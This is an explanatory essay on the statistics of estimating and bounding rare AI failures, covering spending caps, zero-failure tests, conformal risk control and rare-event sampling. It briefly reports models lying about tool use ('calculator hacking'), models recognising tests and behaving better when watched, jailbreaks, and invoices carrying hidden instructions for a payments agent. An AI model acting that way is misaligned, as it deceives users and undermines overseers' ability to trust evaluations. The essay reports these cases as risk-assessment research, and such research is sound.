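# Estimating versus bounding catastrophic tail risk from deployed AI systems

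## What is estimated, and what is bounded?

Catastrophic tail risk from a deployed AI system is the risk that the system does something so rare that testing never revealed it and so harmful that a single occurrence matters. Developers and the companies that deploy AI systems have two broad ways to deal with this risk. They can estimate the probability of such a failure from tests that cover far less use than the system will get, or they can limit the harm any failure can do, with controls that hold however probable the failure is.

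Tail risk is hard to estimate partly because tests use far fewer queries than deployed systems receive. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and a year later OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users above one billion. An evaluation set typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). A test of that size would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages, yet at 2.5 billion messages a day that behaviour would occur about 250 times daily. Anthropic's summary of the same research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past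 a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after a million attempts in real use.

Language models also increasingly act as agents, calling software functions known as tools to read files, send email or move money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public tools by whether they let an agent look something up, reason about it, or change something outside the model. Tools that change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which count installations and miss many hosted services, so the figures probably reflect developers' experiments more than routine work. Most of the tools that change things supported medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. By July 2026, OpenAI counted more than 10 million weekly users of its agent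 products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

### Failures and losses

A *tail event* is an outcome so rare that it is unlikely to appear in a test, and severe enough to matter even if it occurs once. Rarity depends on the size of the test, so the same behaviour can be a tail event for a team that runs a thousand queries and a common problem for one that runs a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses a stricter definition, calling a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never happen in the real world. This includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Most companies also have to worry about many less severe behaviours that this definition excludes.

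The *failure probability* is the chance that one request, drawn from a stated distribution, leads to the failure in question. The Alignment Research Center's notation makes the ingredients explicit:

$$p = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $D$ is the distribution it comes from, $M(x)$ is what the system does in response, and $C$ is a detector that outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Changing $D$, $M$ or $C$ can change $p$, so a claim like "the model fails once in a hundred million requests" is ambiguous unless we know which requests it covers and what counts as a failure.

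$D$ is the *reference distribution*, and it usually gets too little scrutiny. Suppose an agent that pays invoices errs on one in a hundred million ordinary invoices, but on one in a thousand invoices in which a fraudster has hidden instructions. If one invoice in ten thousand comes from a fraudster, these contribute $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$ to the failure probability, ten times as much as ordinary invoices do. Even a perfectly accurate test on ordinary invoices would understate the agent's failure probability in actual use by a factor of eleven, because its reference distribution leaves out the fraudulent ones.

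The measured $p$ also depends on the detector, and the Alignment Research Center says it does not yet know how to build one that catches most catastrophes while still allowing the system to be useful. A payments company has an easier job because its accounts eventually show where the money went. Subtly dangerous advice may leave no such record, and every failure the detector misses lowers the measured $p$ without lowering the real one.

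Even a correct $p$ leaves the size of the loss open. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates a failure $F$ from the harm $H$ that may follow it, since a control can stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and separates both from the *severity* $S$, the size of the harm once it has occurred. For one kind of failure, the expected loss per request is then

$$E[L] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid H, F]$$

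The identity is the chain rule of probability, so it is always true, and the difficulty is in determining the three numbers. The identity doesn't cover harm that occurs without a failure, such as when a system does exactly what a malicious user wants.

The probability and severity of AI failures can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest loss per incident appears to be rising, because people are giving AI systems more consequential work. A developer who tracked only the probability of failure would see steady improvement and miss the rise in severity.

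*Exposure* is the most that can be lost through a system in a given period if it fails. Bankers use the word a little differently, for one factor in an average loss. Their standard formula for credit risk multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan lost in a default and by the amount outstanding at that moment, the "exposure at default". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the formula to agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius". Exposure as defined here is a ceiling on the loss, so it can be stated without a probability.

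### From one request to ten million

A hypothetical payments agent handles 10 million tasks a day. It mostly reads invoices, matches them to orders and answers suppliers' questions, but occasionally it makes a payment. The failure considered here is a payment to the wrong account, which has probability $p$ per task.

The chance that a single task goes without a failure is $1 - p$. If tasks fail independently of one another, the chance that $N$ of them all go without a failure is $(1 - p)^N$, so the chance of at least one failure is

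$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

which for small $p$ is very close to $1 - e^{-Np}$. The expected number of failures is $Np$. At $p = 10^{-8}$ the agent fails about 0.1 times a day, or 36 times a year. The chance of at least one failure is 9.5% on any given day, about 50% over a week and 95% over thirty days. An agent that gets 99.999999% of its tasks right will, in other words, almost certainly misdirect a payment within a couple of months.

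The expected number $Np$ is correct even if failures come in clumps, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure requires them to be independent. Suppose the agent's errors arise only when a faulty software update makes it misdirect a thousand payments at once. The average can still be 36 failures a year, but a thousand would come on one day about every 27 years, and the chance of any failure in a given year would fall to under 4%. A year without failures would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Such a *common shock*, one cause that makes many systems fail at the same time, is realistic for AI agents because many of them run on the same few underlying models, as Stein points out.

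Requests also differ from one another. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed query, sampled repeatedly, produces the unwanted behaviour. For $n$ particular queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and one sampled answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The average elicitation probability over the reference distribution is the failure probability $p$, and if the queries are independent draws from that distribution, averaging over the draws gives back $1 - (1 - p)^n$. The query-by-query version also shows how the risk is spread across queries. Ten million tasks that each fail with probability $10^{-8}$ have the same average as ten million tasks where one fails with probability 0.1 and the rest never fail. Over one day, the chance of a failure is almost the same in both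 cases. But in the concentrated case, a person who finds the bad task and submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting a failure, compared with about one in ten million for submitting any task ten times in the evenly spread case.

### A ceiling on the payments

If the company caps the agent's total payments at $100,000 a day, and the bank rejects any payment that would exceed the cap, the daily loss from wrong payments cannot exceed $100,000, whatever $p$ is. The table assumes an average loss of $500 per failure.

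| Failure probability $p$ | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Expected loss a day, no cap | Largest possible loss a day, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.001 | 0.1% | $0.50 | $100,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.1 | 9.5% | $50 | $100,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 99.995% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1,000 | practically 100% | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The last column never changes, which is the appeal of a cap. But the cap is a poor forecast of the loss, since at $p = 10^{-8}$ it is two thousand times the expected loss. The period it covers also matters, because a daily cap of $100,000 still permits a loss of $36.5 million over a year if nobody notices that the payments are being misdirected.

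The cap can also block legitimate tasks. It averages one cent per task, which is tolerable only because most tasks in the example involve no payment. If a company's agent paid $50 on every task, it would reach the cap after 2,000 tasks and have to refuse the other 9,998,000.

### An estimate, a probability bound and an exposure bound

Three statements about this agent can sound like the same reassurance: it misdirects a payment about once in a hundred million tasks; with 95% confidence, it does so less than once in three million tasks; and no more than $100,000 can leave the account in a day.

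"About once in a hundred million" is an estimate of $p$, so it can be too high or too low. Its accuracy depends on how closely the reference distribution matches real use, on the detector, and on the estimation method. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch, though not one that develops over time. The Alignment Research Center warns that distribution shift could make an estimate highly uninformative about what happens in practice.

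"Less than once in three million, with 95% confidence" is a *probability bound*, an upper limit on $p$ inferred from data at a stated confidence. Roughly ten million independent test tasks without a failure would support it. It is a weaker claim than an estimate because it does not specify a particular value of $p$, but it still depends on the reference distribution, the detector, and the tested system being the one the company runs. The 95% describes the procedure, which sets the limit too low in at most one case in twenty. The bound does not limit the financial loss from a failure. A failure probability just under it would allow about three failures a day, each with a loss of any size.

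The $100,000 limit is an *exposure bound*, a limit on exposure that is enforced outside the model and meant to hold whatever the failure probability is. It relies on the mechanism working and every payment passing through it, not on a reference distribution. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared spending ledger for fleets of agents and states precisely what its guarantee requires. Total charges stay within the budget provided that the system knows who is spending, every part of it agrees on the remaining balance, a repeated message cannot corrupt the count, and the charge for each action comes from a trusted specification, never from the agent.

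Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also distinguish a bound on charges from a bound on actual losses. Their proposed ledger charges a high estimate of the *irreversible loss*, the part of a purchase's value that remains lost after every available correction, refund or recovery. In the paper's simulation, that is 52 cents on the dollar. If recoveries turn out worse than estimated, actual losses can exceed the budget even though the recorded charges do not. A bound on exposure can therefore depend on an estimate. Counting every payment at face value, as the bank does in the example, avoids this but blocks more legitimate business.

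An exposure bound limits possible losses but doesn't show that an agent is reliable. An agent that sent every payment to the wrong account would still comply with the $100,000 cap every day. Payment cards for AI agents are now coming onto the market, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still buy things it had no authority to buy.

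*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a settlement standard in which an underwriter reimburses users when an agent mishandles their funds. This insurance can limit the user's loss, but it moves the loss to the underwriter, who then needs to know how large it can get. The paper also shows how easily a limit on one loss can be mistaken for a limit on the total loss. It treats the user of a tax-filing agent as risking only the service fee, although its introduction lists penalties, audits and legal disputes among the possible results of a bad filing.

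The payment cap also fails to limit harms that involve no payment, such as the agent emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The company could limit that exposure, for instance by restricting how many records the agent can read, but this would be a second bound in a different unit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate accounts where money, lost data and legal liability have no common measure, and Srivastava declines to convert non-monetary harms into prices. Harmful information is harder to bound, because one correct set of instructions for making a dangerous chemical may be all that a malicious user needs. A daily limit on such answers would have to be zero, and enforcing it would require a detector that recognises them before they go out. The chance that the detector misses one is another failure probability to estimate.

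## What can a test without failures show?

The best result a test can give is that nothing goes wrong. The bound given above for the payments agent, less than one failure in three million tasks at 95% confidence, rests on such a result. If the failure probability is $p$ and the company runs $n$ independent test tasks drawn from the reference distribution, all of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the luckier a clean test would be, and the 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that luck has a chance of exactly one in twenty:

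$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the rule to the payments agent and its 10 million tasks a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Failures a day the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
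| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 10 million | 3 in ten million | 3 |
| 11 billion | 2.7 in ten billion | 0.0027, or one a year |

To show that the agent's expected number of failures over some period is below one, the company needs to run about three times as many tests as there are tasks in that period, all without a failure. For a year, that means 11 billion tests, or three years of traffic.

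The first two rows are the sizes of real AI safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance that a model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would complete such a test without a failure. The chance is 59% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% for StrongREJECT, which has 313. Reducing it to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, and the largest test in the review had 2,100.

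### Requirements that no test can confirm

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

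Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. That is over a million years for a single copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

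Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation requirement, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last of them caused a failure. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent bugs appear first, so the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

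Redundancy is the other way around the problem. If three separately written programs fail independently, each on one input in a million, a majority vote among them fails on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Demonstrating independence for highly reliable programs would require measuring how often they fail together, which is as hard as the original problem. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. The same objection applies when a company uses one language model to check payments made by another, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

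Littlewood and Strigini approach the question through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents beliefs before testing, and updates it on the results. For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has this chance of surviving another $t$ hours:

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

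Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half. The same formula works for tasks, so after ten million tasks without a failure, the payments agent has an even chance of completing the next ten million without one. An assessor who starts out more optimistic will end up more confident, but most of that confidence will come from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

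Such a belief could come from the developers' track record, but track records are short. If all $n$ systems built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else about the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes. Combining a track record with testing gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination still falls short of the strictest requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

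Computing has become much cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and agreed that engineers could now run far more simulated tests. They said this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results is trustworthy. They also objected that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, beyond which testing is useless. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

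Many tests of an AI agent can run in parallel, so cost is a bigger obstacle than time. At one cent a test, 11 billion tests would cost $110 million, and someone would still have to check where each payment went. If the detector catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If it can't recognise some kind of failure, no number of clean tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

### When tests resemble one another

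The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a company generates a million test invoices from 10,000 templates, and the hundred invoices from each template always pass or fail together. The company has run only 10,000 independent tests, so the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows 3,000 failures a day instead of 30.

An assessor usually can't be sure how similar the tests are in the ways that matter. *Conservative Bayesian inference* can take such doubts into account. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of $p$. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a few statements they can defend, then finds the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them.

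An example in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, has an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that $p$ is at most $10^{-5}$, and who wants to show that it is at most $10^{-4}$. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly $10^{-5}$ and the other 25% just above $10^{-4}$. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence $c$ is

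$$c = \frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests. The rule of three would require 30,000, and the assessor's initial confidence makes up the difference.

A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), allows for tests that depend on one another. Its model has a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this equals $p$, the tests are independent. If it equals 1, every test has the same result as the first, and a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per request passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

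Suppose the assessor in the example puts just 5% on the possibility that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, that 5% belongs to a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 requests and whose tests all turn out alike:

$$c = \frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.20\,(1-10^{-4})^n + 0.05\,(1-10^{-4})}$$

Confidence now peaks at about 90% after 36,000 tests without failures, so it never reaches 95%. It then falls to 85% after 100,000 tests and 43% after 300,000. An assessor who assumed independence would be practically certain after 300,000 tests, which is why Salako and Zhao call the assumption potentially "extremely optimistic".

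A long run of tests without failures can reduce confidence in a system. A system that fails once in 100,000 requests has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, so a perfect record of that length makes other explanations more plausible, for example that the tests are unrepresentatively easy or that the detector misses failures. In Salako and Zhao's analysis of autonomous vehicles, a few isolated failures can even increase confidence in the long run, because they show that the tests do not all have the same outcome.

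If the assessor had started out 75% confident that the software contained no faults, confidence would level off just under 94% instead of collapsing. That initial confidence may be reasonable for a simple nuclear protection system, but hardly for a language model.

The worst-case prior is extreme, and an assessor need not believe it. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a conservative prior for one claim, such as a bound on $p$, may not be conservative for another, such as a prediction that the next million tasks will succeed. I take the falling curve more as a guide to where effort should go than as a forecast. After tens of thousands of tests without failures, the assessor in the example would gain more from evidence that the tests are varied, or from planting known failures to see whether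 the detector catches them, than from more tests of the same kind.

### Guarantees for any distribution

Some statistical guarantees are called distribution-free, because they hold whatever the distribution of inputs looks like. The rule of three is a special case of one of these, the exact binomial or *Clopper-Pearson* limit. After $k$ failures in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

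$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about $3/n$. With one failure, it rises to about $4.7/n$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit is zero when testers observe no failures, so they can't tell from the data whether a failure is rare or impossible.

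The formula assumes that the testers chose $n$ in advance. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies these limits to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, suggests saving money by adding tests only while a system still has a realistic chance of meeting its target. That is sensible, but the calculation then has to account for $n$ depending on the results. If a team keeps testing until the bound looks good and then reports it as if $n$ had been fixed, the bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

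*Conformal risk control* is a distribution-free way to choose a setting, such as how suspicious a payment has to look before a monitor blocks it. Let $\lambda$ be the strictness of the monitor, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ the average loss that gets past it on $n$ calibration tasks, and $B$ the largest loss a single task can cause. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the procedure is to choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

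$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next task is then at most $\alpha$. The term $B/(n+1)$ is included because the next task might be the worst possible one. The method therefore can't guarantee an expected loss below $B/(n+1)$, even if no loss gets past the monitor in calibration.

For the payments agent with its cap of $100,000 a day, $B$ is $100,000, since one wrong payment could use up the whole cap. If the company ran 10 million calibration tasks, a full day's traffic, without any loss, the guarantee would be an expected loss of at most one cent a task, or $100,000 a day, which the cap already ensures. If the company also limited each payment to $500, this exposure bound would tighten the statistical guarantee from the same data by a factor of 200, to an expected loss of at most $500 a day.

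The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next task, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a company that calibrates once may have drawn an unlucky sample and chosen too lenient a setting. The standard method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. This requirement could fail if suppliers resubmit blocked invoices and get paid twice. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, provided the procedure for choosing the setting is stable enough when the data change slightly.

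Conversations are a further difficulty because a model has a new chance to fail at every turn. If each turn is guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 99%, multiplying the guarantees gives only 82% over 20 turns and 37% over 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by grouping the states of a conversation into modes, bounding the risk within each mode and in each move between modes, and finding the worst path through them. In tests, six language models were safer than the certified bounds. This is expected if the bounds are valid, but very loose bounds would pass the same check.

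A guarantee can also apply to an individual prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. A low number marks a prompt that needs stronger checks. According to the paper, with about ten sampled answers per prompt, an unsafe answer that occurs once in a million will normally go unseen.

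"Distribution-free" is a slightly misleading name, because these guarantees allow a reference distribution of any shape but require it to be the same in testing and in use. Conformal risk control requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the calibration tasks and the next task could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. Fraudsters who adapt to the monitor violate this condition, as does a new group of customers. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that one model has different failure probabilities for different users, since they ask for different things and may disagree about what counts as a failure. A bound for the average user could therefore be far too low for some users.

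### OpenAI's simulated deployments

An AI developer can get closer to the right reference distribution by testing on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that takes conversations people had with an earlier model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write another. An automated grader counts unwanted behaviours in the new answers to forecast how often they will occur after release. The same grader then counts them in real use, which can show that the forecast was wrong. Most safety tests don't make predictions that can be checked this way.

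The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. With four models in under eight months, none was in use for close to three years before its successor arrived. The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages would typically be forecast at about 7 or 15.

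The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. For prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. One of the best forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 answers, against a forecast of 198. But across all 20 categories, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, although the researchers had registered a prediction in advance that it would be. They also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

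The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three.

Sampling error can't explain a miss of that size. The GPT-5.2 data contained about 200,000 conversations. If the simulation used all of them, a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases, and the exact 95% upper limit would have been under 5 in 100,000. The real rate was at least seven times that limit. The binomial calculation would have been correct for the system tested, which differed from the one people went on to use.

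Williams and colleagues traced the errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the simulated and real rates then comes from the simulation, for example from tools that respond differently. They measured the effect of changed inputs by comparing simulations on old and new conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used a different version of the answer-generating software than production did, which they say they have since fixed.

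This is encouraging, because a developer can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the factor of 2.5 applies to similar models released a few months apart, and the researchers caution that it provides little evidence about what would happen after a large change in capabilities. The data also exclude business customers, programmers who access the models directly, and conversations with file attachments.

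Realistic conversations also help because models often recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, it will fail more often in use than in the test, and more tests of the same kind will only measure the lower failure probability more precisely. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional evaluations. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

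Agents are harder to simulate, since a test of the payments agent shouldn't move real money. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the second model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, another model could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. That other model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

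OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a behaviour just below that rate would occur about 12,500 times a day. For the payments agent, the same rate would mean 50 misdirected payments a day. The minimum detectable rate was higher for behaviours that nobody had anticipated. The researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, which in 700,000 conversations meant a rate of about 1 in 35,000. To detect rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. They add that this would still miss failures that arise from a model's new abilities if the old conversations give it no occasion to use them.

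## Can better sampling reach rarer failures?

Williams and colleagues' suggestion, to sample more of the conversations in which failures are likely and correct for it afterwards, describes a technique called *importance sampling*. Requests in real use come from the reference distribution $p$. The tester draws them from another distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and weights each failure by how likely the request is under $p$ compared with $q$:

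$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_F(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ is 1 if request $x$ leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal as long as $q$ gives a nonzero probability to every request that can lead to a failure.

With fraud included, the payments agent has a failure probability of $1.1\times10^{-7}$: it errs on one in a thousand fraudulent invoices, which make up one in ten thousand, and on one in a hundred million ordinary ones. A tester would need about 450 million typical invoices to see 50 failures. Suppose the tester uses only 100,000 invoices but makes half of them fraudulent. The fraudulent half also produces about 50 failures. Fraudulent invoices are 5,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is

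$$\frac{50 \times 1/5{,}000}{100{,}000} = 10^{-7}$$

This is within 10% of the truth, for less than a four-thousandth of the work.

The missing 10% comes from ordinary invoices. The test contains 50,000 of them, so it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one that fails. Ordinary invoices are half as common in the test as in real use, so a failure among them gets a weight of 2. A single one raises the estimate to about $2\times10^{-5}$, nearly 200 times too high. Over many repetitions these errors average out, which is why statisticians call the method *unbiased*. But a company that runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate that leaves out the 10%.

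The ideal sampling distribution $q$ would sample only failing requests, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one sample would be enough to determine it. But to construct this $q$, the tester would need to know in advance which requests fail, so practical methods approximate it.

### Approaching a failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure through a series of less extreme events. It needs a score $s$ that rises as the system gets closer to failing, and a series of levels $L_1 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which counts as failure:

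$$\mathbb{P}(s \ge L_K) = \mathbb{P}(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\mathbb{P}(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

Four steps with a probability of 0.1 each give $10^{-4}$, and a probability of 0.1 is easy to measure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to study runaway answers of 20,000 tokens or more (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write). Their system, RARETRAP, needs only a model's prompts and responses, so it also works on commercial models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it started with 1,000 prompts, of which the top tenth produced answers of at least 878 tokens. It varied those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the answer stayed above 878 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts again. It then repeated the process with the top tenth of each new set, raising the cutoff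 to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the fourth set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a runaway answer is therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 3 in 10,000. The procedure used 3,700 answers, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one runaway answer.

If the samples within each step were independent, four steps with a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 samples each would give a standard error of 19% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 samples to match that. The real error is larger because the varied prompts resemble one another. Eshra and colleagues compared four of their results with direct sampling and found that they agreed well, but they don't claim the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities.

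Length is a convenient score because an answer can't reach 20,000 tokens without passing 10,000. A misdirected payment has no such natural score. The tester could use the probability that the agent assigns to a wrong account number, but this would help only if near misses are more common than actual errors.

### A comparison on small models

To measure how accurate such methods are, researchers need failures whose probability they already know. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a benchmark from three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" was the model choosing a particular next token. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and selected tokens that the model chose with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with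 only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls, too few for most of the events to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

Researchers have tried two versions of importance sampling. The simpler one makes input tokens more common if they tend to push the model towards the target, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

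The alternative was *activation extrapolation*, which records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs. It then fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token, without looking for failing inputs. The table gives each method's average loss over eight kinds of input, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
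|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. An estimate that is 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low has a loss of 1.48, so even the best method was often far off.

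The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. A company testing its own model would not have those true probabilities.

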